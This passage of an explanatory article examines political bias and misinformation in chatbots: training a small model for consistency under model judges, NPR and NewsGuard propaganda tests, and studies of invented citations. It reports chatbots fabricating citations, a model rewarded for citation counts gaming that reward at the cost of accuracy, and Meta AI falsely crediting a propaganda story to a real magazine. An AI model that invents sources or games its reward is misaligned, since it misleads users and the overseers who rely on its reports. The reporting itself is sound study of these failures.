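The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. Its Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%, higher than any of the leading models they tested. On Anthropic's even-handedness test, which uses quite different prompts, the model's score rose from 82% to 98%. Instructions alone had failed to raise both consistency scores for Claude Opus 4.7, so the result is good evidence that training can improve both when a prompt may not.

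### Relying on model judges and a midpoint

A model trained on one judge's scores may learn that judge's preferences. To guard against this, Phan and colleagues trained with Gemini as the judge, reported scores from GPT-5.5, and then repeated the evaluation with other judges. The trained model had the highest average of the two scores under every judge, but the size of the gain varied. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.6% to 45.2%.

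All of these judges are language models using the same list of 38 biased techniques as the training, so they could all miss the same kinds of bias. The test also resembles the training, since both use questions about how good or bad a politician or policy is. Ratings by people from both political sides would be a stronger check.

Neither training judge is required by its instructions to open sources. Both reward specific evidence, such as dates and statistics, so an invented statistic could score as high as a real one. A developer would need to combine this training with a reward for citations that support the answer's claims.

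Another weakness is that the midpoint between left and right may not match what most people think. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers could aim for the views of a citizens' assembly instead. They also warn that lopsided reference answers would shift the midpoint. When they checked several models as possible writers of these answers, more than half of GPT-5.5's pairs of answers were too similar to be useful.

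Even perfect reference answers wouldn't make the midpoint accurate on a question of fact. Suppose the left-wing answer about the demolitions stressed the Supreme Court's ruling and the right-wing one barely mentioned it. If a chatbot's answer then stated the ruling plainly, a judge might score it as slightly left-wing and halve its reward. The researchers aimed to leave consensus positions alone, but the scale doesn't separate settled parts of a question from open ones.

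The usefulness score creates the opposite problem on questions of value. An answer earns full marks only if it "commits to a judgment", though the judgment can be qualified. This requirement suits a question about whether a policy worked, but it pushes the chatbot towards a verdict it should leave to the reader when the question is whether a family should lose its home for one member's alleged crime.

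### What users can ask

Users can't retrain a chatbot, but they can ask follow-up questions. Three would expose most of the sample's faults:

- "Who says so? Name someone on each side and link to their own words."
- "Has a court ruled on this? Give the court, the date and what is still undecided."
- "Which way does the evidence point, and how strong is it?"

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, recommends a simpler follow-up. He told NPR that he asks a chatbot to take a "second whack" at the question by looking at the evidence and sources again and summarising them. In his experience, the second answer is usually better.

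NPR didn't test this advice, and a second answer can be different without being better. A user who writes "Are you sure it's legal?" may also push the chatbot towards the answer the user seems to want. Caulfield's wording avoids this because the user asks about the evidence without hinting at a conclusion.

His advice appeared in NPR's August 2026 report on the test it ran with NewsGuard. The researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories from foreign propaganda, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July they asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex) all 30 questions.

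Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to start by correcting the claim, analyse the premise or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. Chatbots failed to challenge the false story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), compared with 18 of 120 result pages (15%) for search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk the story in most cases.

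The test judged search pages more leniently than chatbots. A search page failed only if all its relevant results repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page with one good link passed even if few readers would click it. This makes the chatbots' lower failure rate more impressive. But the test covered well-documented propaganda, and Google objected that such questions are rare. In separate research that Abu-Fadel describes, models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Users should therefore be more careful with a local dispute that few reporters have covered.

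In another test, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten AI tools repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The questions and tools differed from those in NPR's test, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether chatbots improved. But they suggest that a chatbot that always answers needs better sources than one that sometimes refuses.

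### How remedies go wrong

Asking for links can produce fake ones. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of downloadable models. Some were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and others had been trained further to follow instructions. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invented ones in the further-trained versions but lowered it in the base models, a difference in effect of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer didn't have the same effect.

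Naboulsi doesn't claim to know the cause. Training may have rewarded answers that looked well sourced, or the models may have been following the instruction to cite something. The questions tested what the models had memorised, so chatbots that search the web may do better. Users should keep search on, open the links they get, and tell the chatbot that "I couldn't find a source" is an acceptable answer. That permission may not be enough, because the models in this study almost never used it.

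Rewarding the number of links is riskier still. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately rewarded a model for producing more citations, legal jargon and words, but not for being right. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, citations rose from about one in every 18 answers to six in every ten. The share of answers that gave a clear yes or no in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

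That collapse was partly mechanical, because the reward favoured answers longer than the limit allowed, so the text often ran out before the final yes or no. Sahoo and Shenk can't separate this effect from a learned reluctance to commit. Either way, the model produced more legal-sounding text and fewer usable answers, and every case name checked passed a test of whether it looked plausible.

Chatbots can also add caveats that protect the answer from criticism without helping the reader, such as "This is a complex issue", which could follow any answer. A useful caveat identifies what is unknown, as in "There is no reliable national count of punitive demolitions". A caveat is also less useful when it comes late. In NPR's test, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

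The same answer credited the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; the story came from a video impersonating the magazine. This false credit was worse than a vague "some people say" because it lent the story a real magazine's reputation. ChatGPT handled a similar problem better when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. It wrote that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, and that they weren't from audited data.

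A chatbot pushed to name the "supporters" of the demolitions might write "Yogi Adityanath says demolitions deter crime". This mistake is subtler than writing "supporters say" because the sentence looks better sourced. The chief minister used the bulldozer as a campaign symbol, but that doesn't show he made this claim. Until the chatbot finds a statement in which he does, it should describe the campaign and leave out deterrence.
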